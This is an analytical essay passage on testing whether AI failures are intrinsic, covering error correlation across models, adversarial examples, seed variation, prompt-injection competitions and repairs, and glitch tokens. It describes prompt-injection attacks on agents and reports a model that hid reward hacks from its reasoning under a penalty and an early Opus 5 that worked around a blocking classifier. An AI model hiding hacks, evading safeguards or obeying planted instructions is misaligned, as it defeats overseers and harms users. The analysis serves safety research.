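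Models with different names can still share an origin. On the Stanford leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Whatever the explanation, it would be a mistake to count a failure found in both as two independent cases.

Models within a family are even less independent. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) sorted mathematical errors by type and found similar proportions across Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The same was true of Llama models. A failure that appears in six sizes of Qwen may still have a single origin in Qwen's data or training.

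These causes are hard to separate after the fact. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro suggests shared web data, similar post-training and similar architecture as explanations but doesn't test them against one another.

Part of that correlation also comes from how Spiro measures error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). If two ideal forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, even though neither has made a mistake. Forecasting errors are therefore poor evidence of a shared defect unless investigators can separate bad judgment from luck.

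To find out whether a shared ingredient causes the failure, investigators need models that differ in that ingredient and are otherwise as similar as possible. If a model that takes individual letters as input counts them correctly and a similar model that takes tokens doesn't, the tokens are a likely cause. Testing more models that all take tokens would not show whether tokens are the cause.

### How many independent models are there?

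A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence a group of similar models provides. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. If the errors have a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the group is equivalent to fewer than n independent models. It is equivalent to all n when ρ = 0 and to only one when ρ = 1, however large n is.

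*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

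Kohli estimates that a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. The models also shared a bias toward seeing contradictions that weren't there, which accounted for about half of their mistakes when all nine were wrong.

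As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. Adding similar models would not raise it past that limit, though adding models with less correlated errors could. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 judges of product labels, some of which used the same model family with different prompts. The average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

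A test for shared failures has to measure the correlation between models' errors, not between their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, but it calculates this from their votes. Five models that were always right would always agree, so this method would count them as one.

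A small effective number of independent models weakens the evidence that a failure is intrinsic. Suppose that a fifth of all training recipes that reach the required capability would avoid the failure. The chance that nine independent recipes all show it is 0.8^9, or about 13%, so nine failures out of nine would be fairly surprising. If the nine models represent only two independent recipes, the chance rises to 0.8^2, or 64%, so the same result would be likely even though the failure is avoidable. Kohli's figure concerns errors on particular items rather than a count of recipes, but the same caution applies.

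### Brittle patterns in image data

Image classifiers are the best-known case of a failure that may recur for a deeper reason than shared training recipes. An attacker can alter an image in ways people can't see but that make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others with different architectures and separately collected training data, and some attacks on language models also work across model families.

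Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced this shared failure to the data. They argue that image collections contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict what is in a new picture. Training a classifier for accuracy encourages it to use any pattern that predicts the label. Separately trained classifiers learn many of the same patterns, so altering those patterns can fool all of them.

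"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers altered each training picture until an ordinary classifier placed it in a different class, chosen by a fixed rule, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every new label looked wrong. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on normal ones.

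The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, when it should have done no better than the 10% expected from guessing if the alterations had been meaningless. The visible content of the training pictures would have led it to the wrong classes, so it must have learned from the invisible patterns, and those patterns also predicted the classes of unaltered pictures. Architectures that learned more from such data were also fooled more often by attacks designed for the original classifier.

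If this is right, the failure recurs because the brittle patterns are part of what makes the classifiers accurate. That makes it much closer to an intrinsic failure than to a mistake that several developers copied. But this doesn't prove that accuracy requires the failure. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple artificial problem that a classifier can solve with perfect accuracy and perfect resistance to attack, though ordinary training doesn't find that solution.

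Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) objected that the alterations might also have added faint traces of visible patterns. In a version of the experiment with randomly chosen labels, such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed rule guards against this, because visible patterns then count against the right answer.

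Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful patterns. Nakkiran searched for alterations that would fool one classifier but not ten others trained from different starting points:

| Attack | Fools the target classifier | Fools a newly trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |

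A classifier trained on Nakkiran's altered pictures scored only 2.5% on normal ones, so the alterations contained almost nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such cases exist and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. The exchange is encouraging for investigators because the attacks that worked on other models exploited real patterns in the data, while those that didn't were quirks of one model. Recurrence was informative here because Nakkiran trained the other classifiers from scratch for this test.

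A later objection is that these classifiers may share the failure because they all learned from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also trained models without labels, for example by having them fill in hidden parts of a picture. On one dataset, models trained with labels on the brittle patterns alone kept about 65% of normal performance, but models trained with two of the label-free methods kept less than 15%. Attacks designed for a model trained in one way rarely worked on a model trained in another.

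The brittle patterns are therefore real, but how much a model relies on them depends on how its developers train it. Li and colleagues could still attack the models trained without labels by using different alterations, so the vulnerability recurred even though the errors on particular images did not.

### What one counterexample can show

An intrinsic failure is by definition tied to a capability, so one model that clearly has the capability without the failure outweighs any number of models that fail. This counterexample can be closely related to the failing models, which often makes it more useful because fewer differences could explain why it succeeds. It counts even if nobody understands why it works, although another developer may not be able to copy it until someone does.

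A counterexample has to pass demanding tests. Ilyas and colleagues used one classifier to build a new set of training pictures with most of the brittle patterns removed. Classifiers trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks much better. Engstrom and colleagues presented this as a counterexample to the idea that some standard part of training, such as the architecture, makes classifiers vulnerable whatever the data. Li and colleagues then used a stronger set of attacks and found that the resistance was limited. The data still mattered, but the classifiers were not clear counterexamples for anyone who needed protection against strong attacks.

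Evidence that a failure is avoidable also has to come from one model, or one system that people could use. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% therefore doesn't show that nearly every error was avoidable. The best single model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. No available system scores 98.4%, because picking the right model for each question requires knowing the answers.

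### Training the same model again

A second run of the same training is a good place to look for a counterexample. Each run starts with random weights and usually takes the data in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Changing only the seed produces another model with the same architecture, data and objective.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used this test to separate two explanations for failures outside the laboratory. One is that the training data reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a skin-cancer classifier learned to rely on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict cancer in the training pictures, so any classifier with the best score would use them. If a failure has this cause, every training run should produce it.

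The other explanation is that the data don't determine which of several equally good solutions training will find. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their results differed on tests designed to resemble difficulties in actual use. If one run avoids the failure without losing capability, then the capability doesn't require the failure, and the developer can use that run.

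Language models show similar variation. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports training a small Turkish model three times with the same recipe but different seeds. Two of the runs scored 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, but one failed 30 times on a test of the model's identity and the other failed 59 times, so neither the recipe nor the model's small size made 59 failures unavoidable.

The runs being compared must be similar in general quality. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight runs that differed only in seed never reached the quality of the other five. The researchers separated the weak runs by how well they predicted text, before measuring the property they wanted to study. Without that step, an investigator could mistake a badly trained model for a counterexample, or choose whichever runs supported a favoured conclusion.

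Large models may vary less from one random seed to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of larger models became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones, so failures on unusual inputs may be the most likely to change from run to run.

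Large models can still vary a good deal between runs of the same further training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three such runs on a model with 35 billion weights. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to data or method that the researchers tried. They estimated needing about 11 runs of each version to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. A developer who compares one run before a repair with one run after it could easily mistake random variation for improvement.

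Other behaviour in the same experiment barely varied. All three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, and its average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Behaviour this stable probably comes from something the runs have in common, such as the training examples. Training with more seeds would not show whether the capability requires the behaviour, because every run would use the same examples. The developer would have to change the examples and train again to find out.

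## Does the failure survive targeted repair?

Trying to repair a failure is the most direct of the four tests, because if the repair works and the model keeps its capability, the failure was not intrinsic to that capability. An unsuccessful attempt rules out only that particular repair. Several failed repairs make it more plausible that the failure is intrinsic, but not by much if they were all variations on one idea.

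### Running the test

Investigators start by defining the whole class of failure. Suppose a user reports that an email assistant forwarded private messages because an incoming email contained instructions to do so. Training the assistant to ignore that email would fix only that case. The class includes every case where text from an outsider, whether in an email, a web page or a file, makes the assistant do something its user didn't ask for. Investigators should write down the definition before anyone designs the repair, because afterwards it is tempting to define the failure as whatever the repair fixed.

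Developers then apply the repair, keeping a copy of the original model and changing nothing else. Testers run both versions on cases that weren't used to design the repair. Some of these cases should be adaptive, meaning designed to get around the repair. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, for example, learned to resist misleading tokens at the end of a text but remained vulnerable to them at the beginning.

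Testers also have to measure whether the repair made the model worse at other tasks. An assistant that ignored every email would never obey a malicious one, so the tests need to include ordinary tasks, especially harmless ones that resemble those the model failed, such as handling a colleague's email that contains a to-do list. Testers should repeat the tests whenever the developer trains the model further, because later training changes the same weights and can undo the repair.

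### Removing, suppressing and moving a failure

A repair can lower the failure rate without removing the cause. It can suppress the failure, so that the model behaves well in the conditions developers trained for but fails again in others. It can also move the failure somewhere nobody is measuring.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that made a failure less visible without removing it. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to the reasoning that a model wrote before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26%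 more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

On this estimate, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. Judging the repair by counting suspicious words would have suggested a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more.

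Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that assigned penalties no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Both findings come from small-scale training that was not used for any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold at larger scales. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

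Again, whether the repair worked depends on how investigators describe the failure. The penalty was fairly successful at stopping the model from openly discussing shortcuts, but it didn't help with the shortcuts themselves, and it made the remaining ones harder to find. To catch this kind of displacement, testers need at least one measure that the repair did not act on directly. Google could compare the model's words with its solutions only because it had a separate way of examining the solutions.

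### Why prompt injection has no complete repair

Prompt injection is the best-documented failure that attackers keep reviving after developers repair it. It matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to do things like read email, run commands or make purchases. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the applicant's text as an instruction from the recruiter.

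Security engineers already had a complete repair for a problem that looks very similar, called SQL injection. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. The repair is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database never runs the text as a command, so the repair also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

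A parameterised query makes it impossible for a database to obey outside text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models offer no equivalent. A model receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as a single sequence of tokens and uses all of it in the same way, to predict the next token. Developers can train the model to give some instructions priority, mark outside text as data or run a detector over it. David C argued that each of these measures tries to add a distinction that the technology doesn't make. They make the model less likely to obey the wrong text, but they don't make it impossible.

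From this, David C concludes that prompt injection may well never be "totally mitigated". This architectural argument is a good reason to expect that training alone won't bring the failure rate to exactly zero. It doesn't establish how low the rate can go, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a tolerance of 2%, or of one in ten thousand, is achievable.

### Two competitions

Large public competitions provide the best evidence on how often the attacks work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Participants found at least one successful attack for every kind of violation on every agent. Attacks hidden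 in outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, limited to attacks hidden in outside content. The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

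These rates are much lower than the 27.1% from the first competition, but they aren't directly comparable because the scenarios and the definition of success were different. In most scenarios of the second competition, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the action in about half of those. For a company that wants to prevent the action, hidden or not, the 16% figure is the relevant one.

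The participants could also read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, in which the attacker cannot respond to what the agent does.

Capability explained little of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and the attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily arise by chance with 13 models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though the two had similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak correlation of −0.28 across 19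 models, with success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%. Neither study found the inverse scaling that researchers saw on an early prompt-injection task.

If equally capable models differ so much, developers can lower the failure rate without giving up capability. But even Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the second competition, failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

### How much the repairs have helped

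Developers have since improved on those results. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, chosen because they tended to work on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models had no extra safeguards in this test, while Anthropic reached its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included some. In September, Anthropic reported a better result for Mythos 5.1 on the same benchmark.

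The company also ran three tests with attackers who refine their methods. The table gives the results with reasoning switched on, as the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
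| Web browser | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In all three tests, the safeguards included detectors that check incoming material for planted instructions. The browser test added a classifier that can block the agent from taking a dangerous action. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to the zero in the last row, though the article explains that this result holds only with auto mode on. Results for other models show how much the software contributed. Auto mode reduced the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5. With it on, either model would have looked almost completely repaired, although attacks on the models themselves succeeded about 30% of the time. That may be good enough for a company that always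 runs the safeguards, but anyone who connects the same model to a browser without them still has the original failure.

A classifier that blocked every action would also reduce the attack success rate to zero, so a full test would report how often auto mode stops something the user wanted. During internal use at Anthropic, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change by an early version of Opus 5. The model ran the classifier, worked out which part of its text had triggered the block and found a way around it. A safeguard that a model can examine and experiment with may not remain a barrier for long.

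Nguyen and colleagues did measure how their repairs affected the agents' ordinary work. On a set of especially difficult cases, adding warnings to the agent's instructions cut the success rate of attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%, while existing safety filters designed for chat cut it only to about 44%. The warnings affected ordinary work unevenly, so a developer would have to check the trade-off for each model. The measured rates also depend somewhat on the scoring method. Without defences, the average attack success rate across the whole benchmark was 19.6% when a language model judged the agents' behaviour and 15.4% when a program looked for evidence of the attack.

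To repair GPT-5.6, OpenAI rewarded a model called GPT-Red for finding prompts that made other models violate their instructions, then used those prompts in training, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). One type of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time against Sol.

Sol then failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded. The 0.05% figure may understate Sol's vulnerability because OpenAI used the same attacker to train the model. The 3.77% figure matters more for an agent that reads web pages and email.

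### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates a repair

Suppose 100 different attacks work on a model and testers know 80 of them. If the developer blocks only those 80, the success rate on the test set falls from 100% to zero. But an attacker who picks one of the 100 at random will still succeed a fifth of the time, and one who keeps trying different attacks will soon find one of the remaining 20. In reality there are far more attacks, since anyone can reword one. David C therefore warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

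It also matters which model the attacks were developed against. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks from their competition and tried them on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5, so a test set built from them would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. Yet people who attacked Opus 4.5 directly contributed 44 successful attacks to the researchers' collection. Those 44 attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

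This matters for the 2.0% for Opus 5 because the attacks in that test came from a competition against earlier models. The figure measures how well old attacks work on a new model, and people attacking Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it was still setting up a public bounty for attacks on Opus 5 when it released the model. Even Anthropic's adaptive coding test used an attacker that had practised on earlier models.

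A single test can be very misleading. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Yet 29.7% of attacks on the same model succeeded in the browser test, eight times the rate for Opus 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists resistance to prompt injection among the areas where Mythos 5 and its safeguards got worse, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this beneath a reassuring headline. Developers cannot assume that a new model keeps the repairs made to an older one.

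Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded most often against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6 (3.77%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). On the Gray Swan set, the order was reversed, with success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Someone who saw only one of these results could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether capability makes the failure worse from someone who saw only the other.

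A fixed test also becomes less useful once models do well on it. The first competition produced a benchmark of 4,700 attacks. Most agents broke nearly all the rules it tested within 10 to 100 tries. Claude models later came so close to the maximum score that Anthropic stopped using the benchmark. Those scores reflect real progress against the attacks in the benchmark, but the browser results show that the same class of failure remained.

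### What zero successes can show

If attacks succeed in a share p of scenarios, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent scenarios is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For the 129 browser scenarios, the bound is 2.3%. Anthropic's result is therefore consistent with a system that fails in one of every 44 scenarios, and it narrowly misses showing that the rate is below a tolerance of 2%. A tolerance of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 scenarios without a success.

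The sample size should be 129, the number of scenarios, even though the attacker made ten attempts in each, because attempts on the same scenario are not independent. If the safeguards recognise something about a scenario, they will probably stop all ten. Counting every attempt separately (n = 1,290) would therefore make the bound too low, at 0.23%. The second run of the test, with reasoning switched off, doesn't increase the sample size either, because it used the same 129 scenarios.

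The bound also assumes that future scenarios come from the same source as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has spent a month studying auto mode. Results on the old scenarios can't limit that risk, no matter how many there are, so adaptive testing has to continue after release.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

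1 − (1 − p)^k.

For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan set, p was 0.2%, so at least one of 15 attempts should succeed about 3.0% of the time. Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding doesn't quite explain the gap, because even a rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The difference is clearer for models that fail more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan test.

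| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Successes cluster because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. If attacks had a 5% chance of success in 4 of every 100 scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average success rate would be 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. After 15 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in about 2.1% of them, and more attempts could never raise that figure above 4%. If every scenario had the same 0.2% chance, 200 attempts on each would succeed at least once in about a third of them.

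The computer-use test is an extreme example of successful attacks being concentrated in a few scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. In the coding test, if every attempt had independently had the measured chance of success, about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did.

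Clustering partly helps developers, because a few weak scenarios are easier to study and repair than a small, uniform risk. But an attacker who finds one of them can expect to succeed after a dozen or so attempts, even though the overall rate is 0.54%. Failed attempts do leave traces, and David C recommends logging and investigating failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

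### Is prompt injection intrinsic?

The security writer Bruce Schneier responded to the Opus 5 results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026). He claimed that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", but agreed that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected in the comments that the paper Schneier linked to does not prove the general claim. The reader said the paper is about jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. They found it plausible that models which take in a single stream of tokens can always be confused to some degree, but thought that other architectures could avoid the problem.

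Another commenter used information theory to defend the impossibility claim, arguing that two parties who share some knowledge can always hide a message from a third, so no filter on a model's input or output can catch every planted instruction. This is a fair objection to relying on filters. But it doesn't show how often a hidden message would get a model to do something harmful, and it doesn't apply to a repair that limits the harm a deceived model can do.

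Schneier's earlier position was closer to the critic's. In 2024, in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, he compared language models with the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried voices and switching commands on the same line. Callers could make free calls by playing the right tone into the phone. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until a new system in the 1980s put commands on a separate channel. Schneier saw no way to separate commands from other input in current language models, because letting their input change their behaviour is what makes them useful, but he expected that a researcher would someday find one.

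Separating instructions from data would help an agent less than it helped the telephone network. A telephone exchange never needs to act on a caller's whistle, and a website's database never needs to run what a visitor types in the name field. But people do ask agents to follow instructions in outside text, such as the installation steps in a program's documentation. If one of those steps is malicious, the agent has to ignore it and carry out the legitimate ones, even though they all arrive through the same channel. A new architecture could tell the agent where each piece of text came from, but the agent would still have to judge which steps serve the user's purpose.

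How close the failure is to being intrinsic therefore depends on the capability. An agent that only summarises documents never needs to obey anything in them, so a model that reliably separated instructions from the text it was given to summarise would do the task just as well. Some of the risk is unavoidable when an agent's task requires it to follow outside instructions.

Developers can also accept that the model will sometimes be deceived and limit what it can do. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then write a summary but not forward or delete messages. A successful injection might still produce a misleading summary, but it could not leak the user's files. The restriction has to be enforced in ordinary code, which works the same way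 however persuasive the email is.

TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got the agent running a vending machine in an OpenAI office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. A few lines of code that enforced a minimum price and checked who had placed each order would have prevented both, even if the model had been deceived just as easily.

These limits work by taking away some capability. An assistant that can't send email while reading a stranger's message can't reply to routine enquiries on its own either. The company can have a person approve each reply, but then it loses part of the time the agent was supposed to save. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when an agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf, and many customers want an agent that can do both. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong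 tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Limiting access already makes the worst harms fixable for agents that can do without one of those two powers. For agents that need both and read text from strangers, the evidence doesn't settle whether the failure is fixable. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Opus 4.5, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". Attack success rates have fallen a good deal since then, though not to zero in every test. Years of incomplete repairs don't establish that the failure is intrinsic, since models also kept failing at long multiplication through several attempted repairs until researchers found the right one.

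## Failures wrongly judged intrinsic

Failure at long multiplication is one of several failures that looked intrinsic but turned out to be at least partly undertrained, meaning that training did not give the model what it needed to learn the right solution. Training may have included too few relevant examples or stopped too early. Even with plenty of examples and training time, a model can fail because small adjustments to its weights never lead it from its starting point to the right solution. This third kind of undertraining is the easiest to mistake for an intrinsic failure, because more data or longer training usually fixes the other two but doesn't help here.

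### Glitch tokens

Before training a language model, developers build its vocabulary with a separate program called a tokenizer. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with very short pieces of text and repeatedly merges common neighbouring pieces into new tokens. A string gets its own token if it is common in the text used to build the tokenizer. That text is usually smaller than the model's training data and may come from different sources. If the string hardly ever appears in the training data, the model has a token it has barely been trained on.

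The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username. Merging also leaves behind fragments such as "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs by itself and is in GPT-2's vocabulary only because it was a step toward "TheNitromeFan".

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In many models, training changes a token's input embedding substantially only when the token appears in the training text, so the embedding of an unused token stays near its starting value or shrinks toward zero. When a user types an unused token, the model receives numbers it never learned to interpret. It may then produce garbled text or answer a different question.

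Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these traces to find undertrained tokens automatically. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they looked for input embeddings unusually close to zero. In models that use the same embeddings for both, training pushes the embeddings of all unused tokens in a similar direction, because the model learns never to predict them. Land and Bartolo therefore looked for embeddings that pointed the same way as those of tokens known to be unused.

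They then tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that make a model repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as undertrained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and found that their measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in the data. They found 175 undertrained tokens in the top 2%, and only 16 more when they tested nearly the whole vocabulary.

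An investigator who looked only at scaling and recurrence could have judged this failure intrinsic. Land and Bartolo found undertrained tokens in every model they list, and larger models did not reliably have fewer. Llama 2 had 20 in its 7-billion-weight version and 32 in its 70-billion-weight version. Different organisations trained GPT-J and Phi-2, yet both models had trouble with the token SolidGoldMagikarp.

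But GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, so they were not independent cases. GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share another tokenizer, are a better comparison. GPT-NeoX's developers trained it on the same dataset they used to build the tokenizer, and it had only 10 undertrained tokens. OLMo's developers used different training data, and their model had more than 17 times as many. The likely cause is therefore a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's, and developers can avoid most of the problem in a new model by using the same data for both.

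That advice is no use to a company with a finished model. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a repair for such models. It defines glitch tokens more broadly, as any that the model cannot repeat, spell or count the characters in. By this definition, about 22,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B are glitch tokens, or 17% of its vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B. Many of the additional tokens are probably well trained, since models also have trouble counting the letters in ordinary words.

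Deleting the merge that creates each glitch token is the obvious repair, since the tokenizer then leaves the string in smaller pieces, but it can also break normal tokens. In Qwen's vocabulary, for example, the glitch token "rastructure" is a step toward "Infrastructure", so deleting its merge also breaks up the longer word. When Tang and colleagues tried this repair on Llama, it fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke almost 10% of the normal ones. The total number of failures went up because normal tokens are much more numerous.

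GlitchPatch runs the tokenizer with its merges unchanged, then uses a lookup table to replace each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. To build the table, Tang and colleagues searched for the split that worked best for each glitch token and kept it only if it also passed tests they hadn't used to choose it. Across ten open models, this fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%, without breaking any normal tokens.

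The weights did not change, so the models must already have been able to handle most of these strings when the text was split into familiar pieces. The remaining 2.3% is a share of vocabulary entries, so a developer would have to weight each token by how often users type it before comparing the figure with a tolerance for failed requests.

A fixable defect can stay unfixed for years. Tang and colleagues cite users who reported glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 long after the cause became known.

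### Long multiplication

Failures at multiplication looked more convincingly intrinsic. Large models from different developers, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 90B, could not reliably multiply two four-digit numbers, and even the obvious repair, fine-tuning models on multiplication, had not fully solved the problem.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies a demanding version of the task, in which the model has to answer without writing out any working. Transformers are the architecture behind almost all current language models.

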